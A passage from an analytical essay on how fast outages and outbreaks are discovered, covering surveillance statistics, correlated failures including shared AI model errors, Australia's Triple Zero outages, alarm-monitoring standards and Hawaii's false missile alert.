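Here α is the false alarm rate and D is the average evidence that each new measurement provides after the change. For the illness example, D is about 1.9 a week. The shortest delay is about 3.3 weeks if officials accept one false alarm in ten years, and about 2.1 weeks if they accept one a year. The simple formula's 2.25 weeks falls between the two.

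An AI system that analysed the same weekly counts would face the same limit. It could still do better than the existing system by using better data, such as doctors' notes from the same day, or by checking counts that nobody had looked at. In Flint the health department was far from the mathematical limit, since nobody examined the data for the summer of 2014 until July 2015.

The delay can also be short when a fault strongly affects the measurements. *Quick Line Outage Identification in Urban Distribution Grids via Smart Meters* applies the same theory to city grids where electricity can take several routes, so a line can fail without customers losing power or having an outage to report. In simulations with hourly voltage readings, the method typically found the broken line within about an hour.

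More data helps only if it contains more of the extra cases. Suppose contaminated water causes 20 extra cases a week, and officials count all 400 weekly stomach complaints instead of the 100 that look most like the new illness. The wait rises from 2.25 weeks to nine, because the same 20 cases are harder to see among 400. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* tested six detection methods on 310 artificial outbreaks and likewise found that the methods worked better when outbreaks were larger and normal counts were lower.

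### How the formula compares with real surveillance

*A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of missing data directly. The researchers simulated waterborne outbreaks of cryptosporidiosis, the illness that struck Milwaukee, in three parts of England. They added the simulated cases to realistic background counts and recorded when the national monitoring system would have raised an alarm.

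In one mostly rural area, the system received only 7% of the data from out-of-hours doctors. Raising this to 100% cut the typical delay in detecting large outbreaks from four days to two, and raised the chance of detecting small ones from 5% to 93%.

The formula would predict a fourteenfold cut in the delay rather than a halving. It assumes a small, steady excess, but a large outbreak from contaminated water far exceeds the normal count within days, so there is little delay to cut. A small outbreak can end before enough cases have built up, so with poor coverage it will probably never be detected. The simulation may overstate the benefit of full coverage, because it scaled up the average number of background cases but not their random variation.

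Monitoring hospital emergency departments detected none of the simulated water outbreaks, even when every department sent data, because Colón-González and colleagues assumed that only about one ill person in 10,000 would visit one.

In England, only about 0.8% of these statistical alarms lead to any public health response, mostly because the rest turn out to be chance. Late data cause another delay that the formula omits. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence* explains that if cases are reported late, each week's count can stay below the threshold until most of them have been reported, and the system may miss the outbreak.

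Records of disease outbreaks give an idea of how long discovery takes. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports a median of eight days from the start of an outbreak to its detection between 2017 and 2019. The median was two days for outbreaks from food or water and 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* compared detection times for 41 health emergencies in five countries with a seven-day target. Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, took a median of six days to detect. Vaccine-preventable diseases took a median of 16 days, and one of those outbreaks took 157 days.

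Many of these delays are shorter than the weeks in the table, probably because a doctor who sees a case of cholera or Lassa fever doesn't need statistics to know something is wrong. Detection was also getting faster. In the African region the median delay fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) found gradual improvement worldwide, though it had slowed in the later years. All these figures leave out outbreaks that nobody found. They also come almost entirely from before ChatGPT's release, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring AI's effect but don't show the effect itself.

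### People don't report independently

The model assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but people who think the operator already knows may not call. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in reports about trees in New York. Their basic model predicted too many repeat reports, so they added a group of incidents that would get no repeat reports, and estimated that about 66% of incidents belonged to it. People may have assumed that someone had already reported the tree, although some trees may have mattered to only one person.

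The bystander effect is the tendency to leave a problem to others. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that many experiments fit a rule in which the share of people who act is inversely proportional to the size of the group. If that held for power cuts, a larger outage would produce no more reports than a small one. If 5% of the homes on a street of 100 reported each hour, the dispatcher would receive five reports an hour. A town of 10,000 homes would also produce five an hour, so the dispatcher would wait four hours for 20 reports. If the town reported at the same 5% rate as the street, the wait would be 2.4 minutes.

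That is almost certainly too pessimistic. Most of the experiments compared only two or three group sizes, and in some situations bystanders later said they had not expected anyone else to help. Large outages also produce many more reports, as the complaints about Microsoft in November 2026 showed. But even a partial effect would matter. If reports grew only with the square root of the number of homes, the town would produce 50 reports an hour and the wait would be 24 minutes, the same as if software lost nine reports in ten.

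Social media could raise or lower r. Someone who sees ten posts about a power cut may assume that the utility already knows and not call, while someone who had blamed a fuse may learn from the posts that the whole street is affected and call.

AI assistants could make people's mistakes more alike. If ten neighbours separately blame their own wiring, each has a separate chance of realising the truth. If all ten ask the same assistant and it blames their wiring, they may all fail to call. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between people's errors and n is the number of people:

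effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies to fewer than 1.5. A market of ten copies did no better than a single copy alone.

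Consulting models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, asking all three is equivalent to getting between 1.1 and 1.2 independent opinions. Some of the models may have seen answers to some questions in training, which could distort the correlations. Forecasting is also a different task from working out why a kitchen has lost power, and residents can look out of the window to see whether their neighbours' lights are off too.

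### Four channels with one weak point

The same arithmetic applies to a town's channels for finding out about an outage. Suppose it has four, and each is down 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are down together 0.01% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a tenth of each channel's downtime comes from one cause that disables all four, such as the loss of a cloud provider they share. That cause is present 1% of the time, so all four are down together about 1% of the time.

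Adding a fifth channel that uses the same cloud provider would barely reduce this figure, but adding one with the same 10% failure rate that fails independently of the others would reduce it to about once in 1,000.

Nuclear engineers have the best records for judging whether a tenth is realistic. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compiles estimates for groups of identical components in American nuclear plants, such as backup pumps. In groups of four, all four failed in about 1.9% of failure events in data from 1980 to 1995, and in 0.3% to 0.5% in later data.

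These percentages are shares of all events, while the tenth is a share of one channel's failures, so they must be converted before they can be used in the calculation. An event that disables all four pumps counts as a failure of each one, so it makes up a larger share of each pump's failures than of all events. The older figure corresponds to roughly 7% of one component's failures and the later ones to between 1% and 2%. At 1.5%, the town's four channels would fail together about once in 630. That is much less often than once in 100, but still 16 times as often as if they failed independently.

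Nuclear plants also have regulators and engineers who look for shared weaknesses and remove them. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that events in which every backup component failed fell from 25 in 1997–2001 to two in 2017–2020. Nobody has the job of removing shared weaknesses from a town's phone lines, feeds and newsrooms, which the town needs most during storms and fires. The paper also finds that when the cause is environmental, such as fire or extreme temperature, simultaneous failures are two to three times as common as in the general estimates.

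Even the nuclear industry lacks good figures for software. Its American regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory in 2024 to explore whether operating records could provide them for digital control systems, and that work was still under way in July 2026.

### Twenty AI filters that reject the same people

In a simulated hiring experiment, AI filters all rejected the same applicant far more often than independent filters would have. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated companies that used language models to rank real CVs, with each company interviewing the top quarter. If 20 companies had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each company picked a language model at random, about 20% received none.

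Call-handling systems in many towns could similarly all mishandle the same unusual fault report. But part of the 20% reflects correct agreement, because some applicants were unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues' other test avoids this problem by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so improving the models may not make their errors more varied.

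*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such comparisons depend on what one counts as normal agreement. Some questions are harder than others, and two unconnected models that both fail on the hard ones will seem to share a fault. This is a good reason not to blame every joint error on shared training data or design.

Using several channels gives less protection against a missed outage when the same cases are hard for all of them. Suppose four unconnected channels each miss 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each misses 10% overall, but all four miss the same case about once in 1,500, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent. If new, local and unusual faults are hard for every channel, buying from four suppliers won't remove this extra risk.

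### News that has to travel

The table shows how long the operator or health department would wait to learn of a disruption, and people elsewhere usually learn later. A national monitor that copies the utility's outage map every 15 minutes adds 7.5 minutes on average, so outsiders would learn of the 10,000-home power cut after about ten minutes, or 32 if nine in ten reports went missing. If the operator is slow to announce a failure, this extra wait can be longer than the operator's own, as it was for Telstra after the Optus failure.

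An operator might also falsify its figures or deny a failure. In the model, this would lower p for a power cut and f for a rise in illness, just as losing reports does. It couldn't keep p at zero for long, because people travel. Suppose a town has 10,000 homes, and each hour someone from one home in 1,000 leaves for another town and mentions the power cut there. That is ten people an hour, or about 240 a day. The first would leave after six minutes on average, so with a half-hour drive the news would arrive in about 36 minutes, whatever the utility's map shows. Nurses, delivery drivers and relatives coming into the town would also see the dark streets.

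The limit is longer at night, after a storm has blocked the roads, or in a hamlet with few residents. It covers only the time until outsiders hear of the failure, not the time until they believe it or learn its cause.

Outside measurements can back up what travellers say. *Down for Failure* (2019) describes a system that detects power cuts by sending test messages to home internet connections. If customers of several internet providers stop replying at once, a power cut is more likely than a fault at one provider. Those connections would still not reply if the utility's map wrongly showed that the power was on. The paper compares the system's results with utility records from Hurricane Florence in 2018.

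Travel does little to reveal a hidden rise in illness, because a visitor who would notice a dark street can't see that a town has 120 cases of stomach illness a week instead of 100. If false records concealed four-fifths of the extra cases, the recorded increase, f, would fall from 20% to 4%, and the time needed to detect it would grow from 2.25 weeks to just over a year. Detection would be faster only if someone had a separate source of data, such as the water samples that Virginia Tech's researchers tested in Flint, or if enough people became so ill that their doctors noticed without counting cases.

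## Which safeguards keep discovery fast?

An operator that investigates the first report of a failure will find real failures sooner but will also spend time on false reports. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to check whether emergency calls are connecting, and a real failure would otherwise last another 12 hours. Even if a minute of the engineer's time mattered as much as a minute without an emergency number, checking every report would be worthwhile if at least one in 72 were true. Sending a warning to a million phones should require stronger evidence, because a false warning does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

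### Alarms that report their own failure

In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators got no warning that their alarm software had frozen. NERC's grid standards were voluntary then and became mandatory in 2007. A later standard, *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires companies that run transmission lines to have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies operators when the alarm software fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* applies the same rule to regional coordinators such as MISO.

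One common design is a "heartbeat", in which a program sends a harmless test alarm through the alarm software every minute and a separate timer warns the operators if several in a row fail to appear. With a limit of three missed alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have learned of the failure at about 14:17, 48 minutes before they lost the first major line. They realised at 15:42. With a limit of one, the warning would have come two minutes earlier, but there would also be a false alarm whenever the computer was briefly busy.

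A test alarm has to take the same path as a real one. A monitor that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have missed the fault in FirstEnergy's system, just as the company's computer staff did.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that operators must also be able to see when data are doubtful, for example because a measurement hasn't changed for too long or someone typed it in by hand. Otherwise, operators can mistake old readings for evidence that the grid is stable.

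NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) shows that NERC was still revising these rules more than 12 years after the blackout, and planned to give companies 18 months to comply once regulators approved them. NERC also removed the word "independent" from the draft, so the monitor can be part of the same computer system as the alarms, provided that one failure can't stop both. That is cheaper than a separate system, but it relies on engineers to foresee every fault the two might share.

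### Test calls to the emergency number

Since 1 November 2025, Australian phone companies have had to test that emergency calls reach emergency operators, including calls that switch to a rival's network. ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages* sets out the rules. The University of Technology Sydney also tests phones twice a year. These tests can find badly designed phones, but only frequent test calls would quickly find a sudden fault like the one at Optus.

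Optus took more than 13 hours to discover its outage, in which about 75% of emergency calls through the faulty equipment failed. If Optus had placed an automatic test call from the affected area every 15 minutes, and test calls had failed as often, the first failed test would have come about 12 minutes into the outage on average. But if 1% of tests fail for harmless reasons, 96 tests a day produce about one false alarm a day. Waiting for two failures in a row would cut that to one every three and a half months, but would raise the average delay to about 39 minutes.

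Frequent testing also takes up capacity. Three networks testing from 50 areas each would make 14,400 calls a day, while Telstra answers about 32,000 real ones. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) explains that when phone companies blocked old handsets in 2024, they contacted the owners directly, partly to keep worried customers from swamping emergency operators with test calls. A machine could answer automatic tests, but those tests wouldn't check the final connection to a person.

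### What Australia changed

After an Optus outage in 2023, a government review by Richard Bean made 18 recommendations, including a Triple Zero Custodian, an office to oversee the whole emergency call system. The government set it up in March 2025, but it still had no legal powers when Optus failed again that September. It gained them on 31 October. The office can now require ACMA, the regulator, to issue orders to phone companies, which face penalties of up to A$30 million for disobeying one, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian*.

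The table shows the main changes in force by late 2026.

| Change | Start | Problem it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies send emergency services live outage information | November 2025 | Other organisations learn late | The company has to notice the outage first |
| A mast that loses its core network shuts down, so phones switch to a rival's | November 2025 | Phones stay connected to a mast that can't carry emergency calls | Probably wouldn't have helped in September 2025, when ordinary calls still worked |
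| Companies publish registers of past outages | June 2026 | Outsiders can't compare companies | Appears after the outage |
| Customers can use rival networks in a disaster | October 2026 | One company's masts fail | Regional areas only, and the companies decide when to switch it on |

The best evidence for acting on a single report comes from a death in Wentworth Falls, New South Wales. On 24 September 2025 someone there tried to call Triple Zero on a Samsung phone and couldn't get through. The phone companies had detected no outage. The custodian asked whether other phones might have the same fault, and 26 days later Telstra reported a software problem in several older Samsung models. In February 2026 the Department of Infrastructure reported that the custodian did not yet have enough information to say whether the call came before or after the person died. Privacy rules limit the custodian's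 access to personal details. The department cites the case as proof that the custodian works. It is judging its own office, but one failed call did lead to the discovery of a fault in thousands of phones.

After that discovery, the companies had to block about 49,000 of the phones because they couldn't be updated. The fault would have mattered only where Telstra's and Optus's networks were both unavailable but Vodafone's still worked, which the department called very unlikely.

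Requiring companies to report outages can also produce too many reports. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, told a Senate inquiry that staff were searching for "red flags" among daily outage emails, some of which were duplicates or concerned tiny outages, according to iTnews' *ACMA altering outage data handling as public register nears*. ACMA could ask for fewer notices, but the rules already leave out small failures. A "major" outage affects more than 100,000 services, or a whole state or territory, for over an hour. In regional areas, an outage counts as "significant" if it affects more than 1,000 services and the company expects it to last more than six hours. An ACMA official couldn't say whether these definitions covered a failure like Optus's, in which most phones worked except for emergency calls. In December 2025 the custodian gave companies a separate protocol for reporting failed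 emergency calls.

A notice is also useless if nobody receives it. Optus sent one about the September 2025 outage to the wrong email address, as SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reported. ACMA's contact list now has 25 addresses for the authorities that would need to know about another outage in the affected states and territory. A monthly test message that each recipient had to acknowledge would cheaply reveal a wrong address.

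The new registers must give each outage's start, end, location and cause, according to ACMA's *Telcos required to publish outage registers from 30 June* (2026). If the registers also showed when the first complaint arrived and when the company itself discovered the outage, anyone could measure how long companies take to recognise failures.

### What Optus promised and what the authorities concluded

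Optus has pledged to carry out all 21 recommendations from Kerry Schott's review, including safer procedures for routine network changes and better cooperation between teams that had worked separately, according to AAP's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*. Optus's chairman also promised financial penalties for staff and dismissal "in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Punishment may make engineers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide that they ignored an alert.

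The court has yet to rule on ACMA's allegations against Optus. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million for the 1,005 alleged breaches. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million for the 2023 outage.

The Senate inquiry's final report, published in September 2026, criticised ACMA as well as the phone companies. According to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*, the report recommended that a new public body replace Telstra in answering emergency calls, and that customers be able to use rival networks during any outage. Telstra objects that a rival's customers could overload its network.

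Important gaps remained in 2026. In January, Telstra still had no duty to tell others what it learned from answering emergency calls, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian—Progress Report* (2026). In May, the networks that carry those calls still had no performance standards, according to the department's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026). The custodian's proposals for changing the law are due in March 2027.

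### Two outages in September 2026

On 11 September 2026 a hardware fault disrupted Optus calls in four states and territories for 76 minutes. Optus said its monitoring had identified the problem within minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Latest Optus outage less severe than before*. That is much faster than in 2025, but this fault was easier to detect because it also affected ordinary calls.

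In the same month, residents of Geurie, a village in New South Wales, had the opposite experience with Telstra. They began reporting internet problems around 7 September, and from 18 September many couldn't get online for several days. Telstra repeatedly told them that there was no problem. At one garage, about 25 drivers filled their tanks before finding that they couldn't pay by card. Telstra later said the fault took longer to find because the local mast had stayed online, with calls and texts still working. In Dubbo Photo News' *Geurie residents and businesses severely impacted by September outages*, one resident said that weekend complaints went to overseas call centres, and that staff in Australia could find no record of them on weekdays.

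Dozens of people had reported the fault accurately, and the company had again trusted its own monitoring instead. An escalation rule could help. If five customers near one mast reported the same fault in a day, someone would test that service, whatever the monitoring showed. In Geurie this would mean loading a web page through the mast, not just checking that the mast was on. The rule would sometimes waste a technician's time, for example when a popular website was down. It would also fail if the call centre didn't record the complaints.

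### What an AI assistant could do differently

Many authorities publish warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol, a machine-readable format. Each message states when the authority sent it, which area it covers, whether it is real or an exercise, and whether it updates or cancels an earlier warning. An assistant with access to these messages could have checked for a cancellation before telling people in Hawaii that their tsunami warning was over. Beaty also proposes that authorities digitally sign their messages and announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning.

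AI companies already refer people to other sources for some questions. During the 2024 American election, ChatGPT directed voters to CanIVote.org, Claude to TurboVote, Gemini to Google Search and Grok to Vote.gov. Grok began doing so after state officials complained about its false answers. Unlike burst water mains, however, elections have dates that are known years ahead.

Google's SOS Alerts put official updates and emergency numbers in search results during a crisis. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, directs Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, directs its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. That instruction comes closest to what someone needs when no authority has announced an outage yet. xAI's instructions tell Grok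 that its knowledge is continuously updated, which could discourage it from expressing uncertainty.

A good answer to someone with a dry tap would make clear that the lack of a notice doesn't rule out an outage. The assistant could say that it had found no notice from the water company as of 3:20 p.m. and that notices can take an hour to appear, then suggest asking a neighbour and calling the company if both homes are dry.

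Asking a neighbour first reduces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dry tap and ten of them have a fault in the street. If the assistant told everyone to call the water company, one call in 100 would be useful. If asking a neighbour ruled out 95% of the household faults, about 60 people would call, and one call in six would be useful. Some people can't ask a neighbour because they live alone on a farm or their neighbours are out, so the assistant should tell them to call anyway to avoid losing their reports.

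A link to an official feed can't help with a failure that officials haven't recognised, such as the lead in Flint's water.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency was running an unannounced drill at a shift change, and the drill's recorded message contained both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real.

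People hid in bathtubs and storm drains, and emergency phone lines jammed. The agency posted on Twitter after 13 minutes that there was no threat, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no message ready for cancelling a false alarm. Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK also sent a false missile alert and corrected it in about five minutes.

Hawaii then prepared a cancellation message, which doesn't delay real alerts, and required two people to approve an alert. The second approval makes a false alert less likely but delays a real one. Officials expected residents to have as little as 12 minutes' warning of a missile, so even one minute spent finding a colleague would matter.

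### Drills and radios

Drills are still worth running after Hawaii's mistake, provided they are clearly labelled and run on a separate system. In October 2025 more than 130 people from Australian phone companies, emergency services and governments rehearsed an outage of Triple Zero. Staff also need practice without their usual software. For an hour a month, some of a utility's dispatchers could locate an imaginary power cut using only phone calls and a paper map, while colleagues watched the real grid. If 20 dispatchers each did this, it would take 240 working hours a year. Similarly, in 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that heavy use of autopilots was eroding their skills.

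Radio can reach people when phone networks fail. FEMA, the American disaster agency, equips 77 stations with backup power and says they can reach more than 90% of the population. Many broadcast on AM, which some carmakers have dropped from their cars because electric motors interfere with it. In September 2025 a House committee voted 50 to 1 for a bill that would make AM reception standard in new cars. Carmakers object to the cost, which the Center for Automotive Research put at $3.8 billion over seven years. They also argue that phone alerts already reach most people, though phones are less help in a blackout that outlasts the phone masts' batteries.

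A battery radio at home is a cheaper safeguard. Sweden's government recommended one in a brochure it sent to every household in 2024. A station can only broadcast what its staff know, so a radio speeds up news for the public more than discovery by the operator. Local reporters can help with both, but they cost far more.

### Checking whether two channels are really separate

An independence audit starts by listing what each channel needs to work: electricity, a phone network, a cloud provider, an AI model, a supplier and staff. Any item that two channels share is a possible common cause of failure. The auditor then switches that item off, or simulates its loss, to see which channels still work. Australia's disaster roaming, which lets customers use a rival's mast, would need such a test. Information Age's *Mobile networks finally get a disaster backup* reports Telstra's warning that roaming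 may not work where backup generators can't supply power. One long power cut could therefore disable both networks.

Since January 2025, the European Union has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. A town could ask the companies that run its emergency lines and alerts for the same information. Suppliers may refuse to name their subcontractors, and a second, separate system costs more to buy and maintain.

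Independent channels also ease the trade-off between speed and false alarms. Suppose a town has four channels, and each raises one false alarm a month. If officials act on any alarm, they respond to four false ones a month. If they wait until two channels raise alarms within an hour of each other, and the channels are independent, chance will produce a false alarm only about once in five years. But if two channels use the same AI model, a single error can make both raise the same false alarm, and officials may mistake the second for confirmation.
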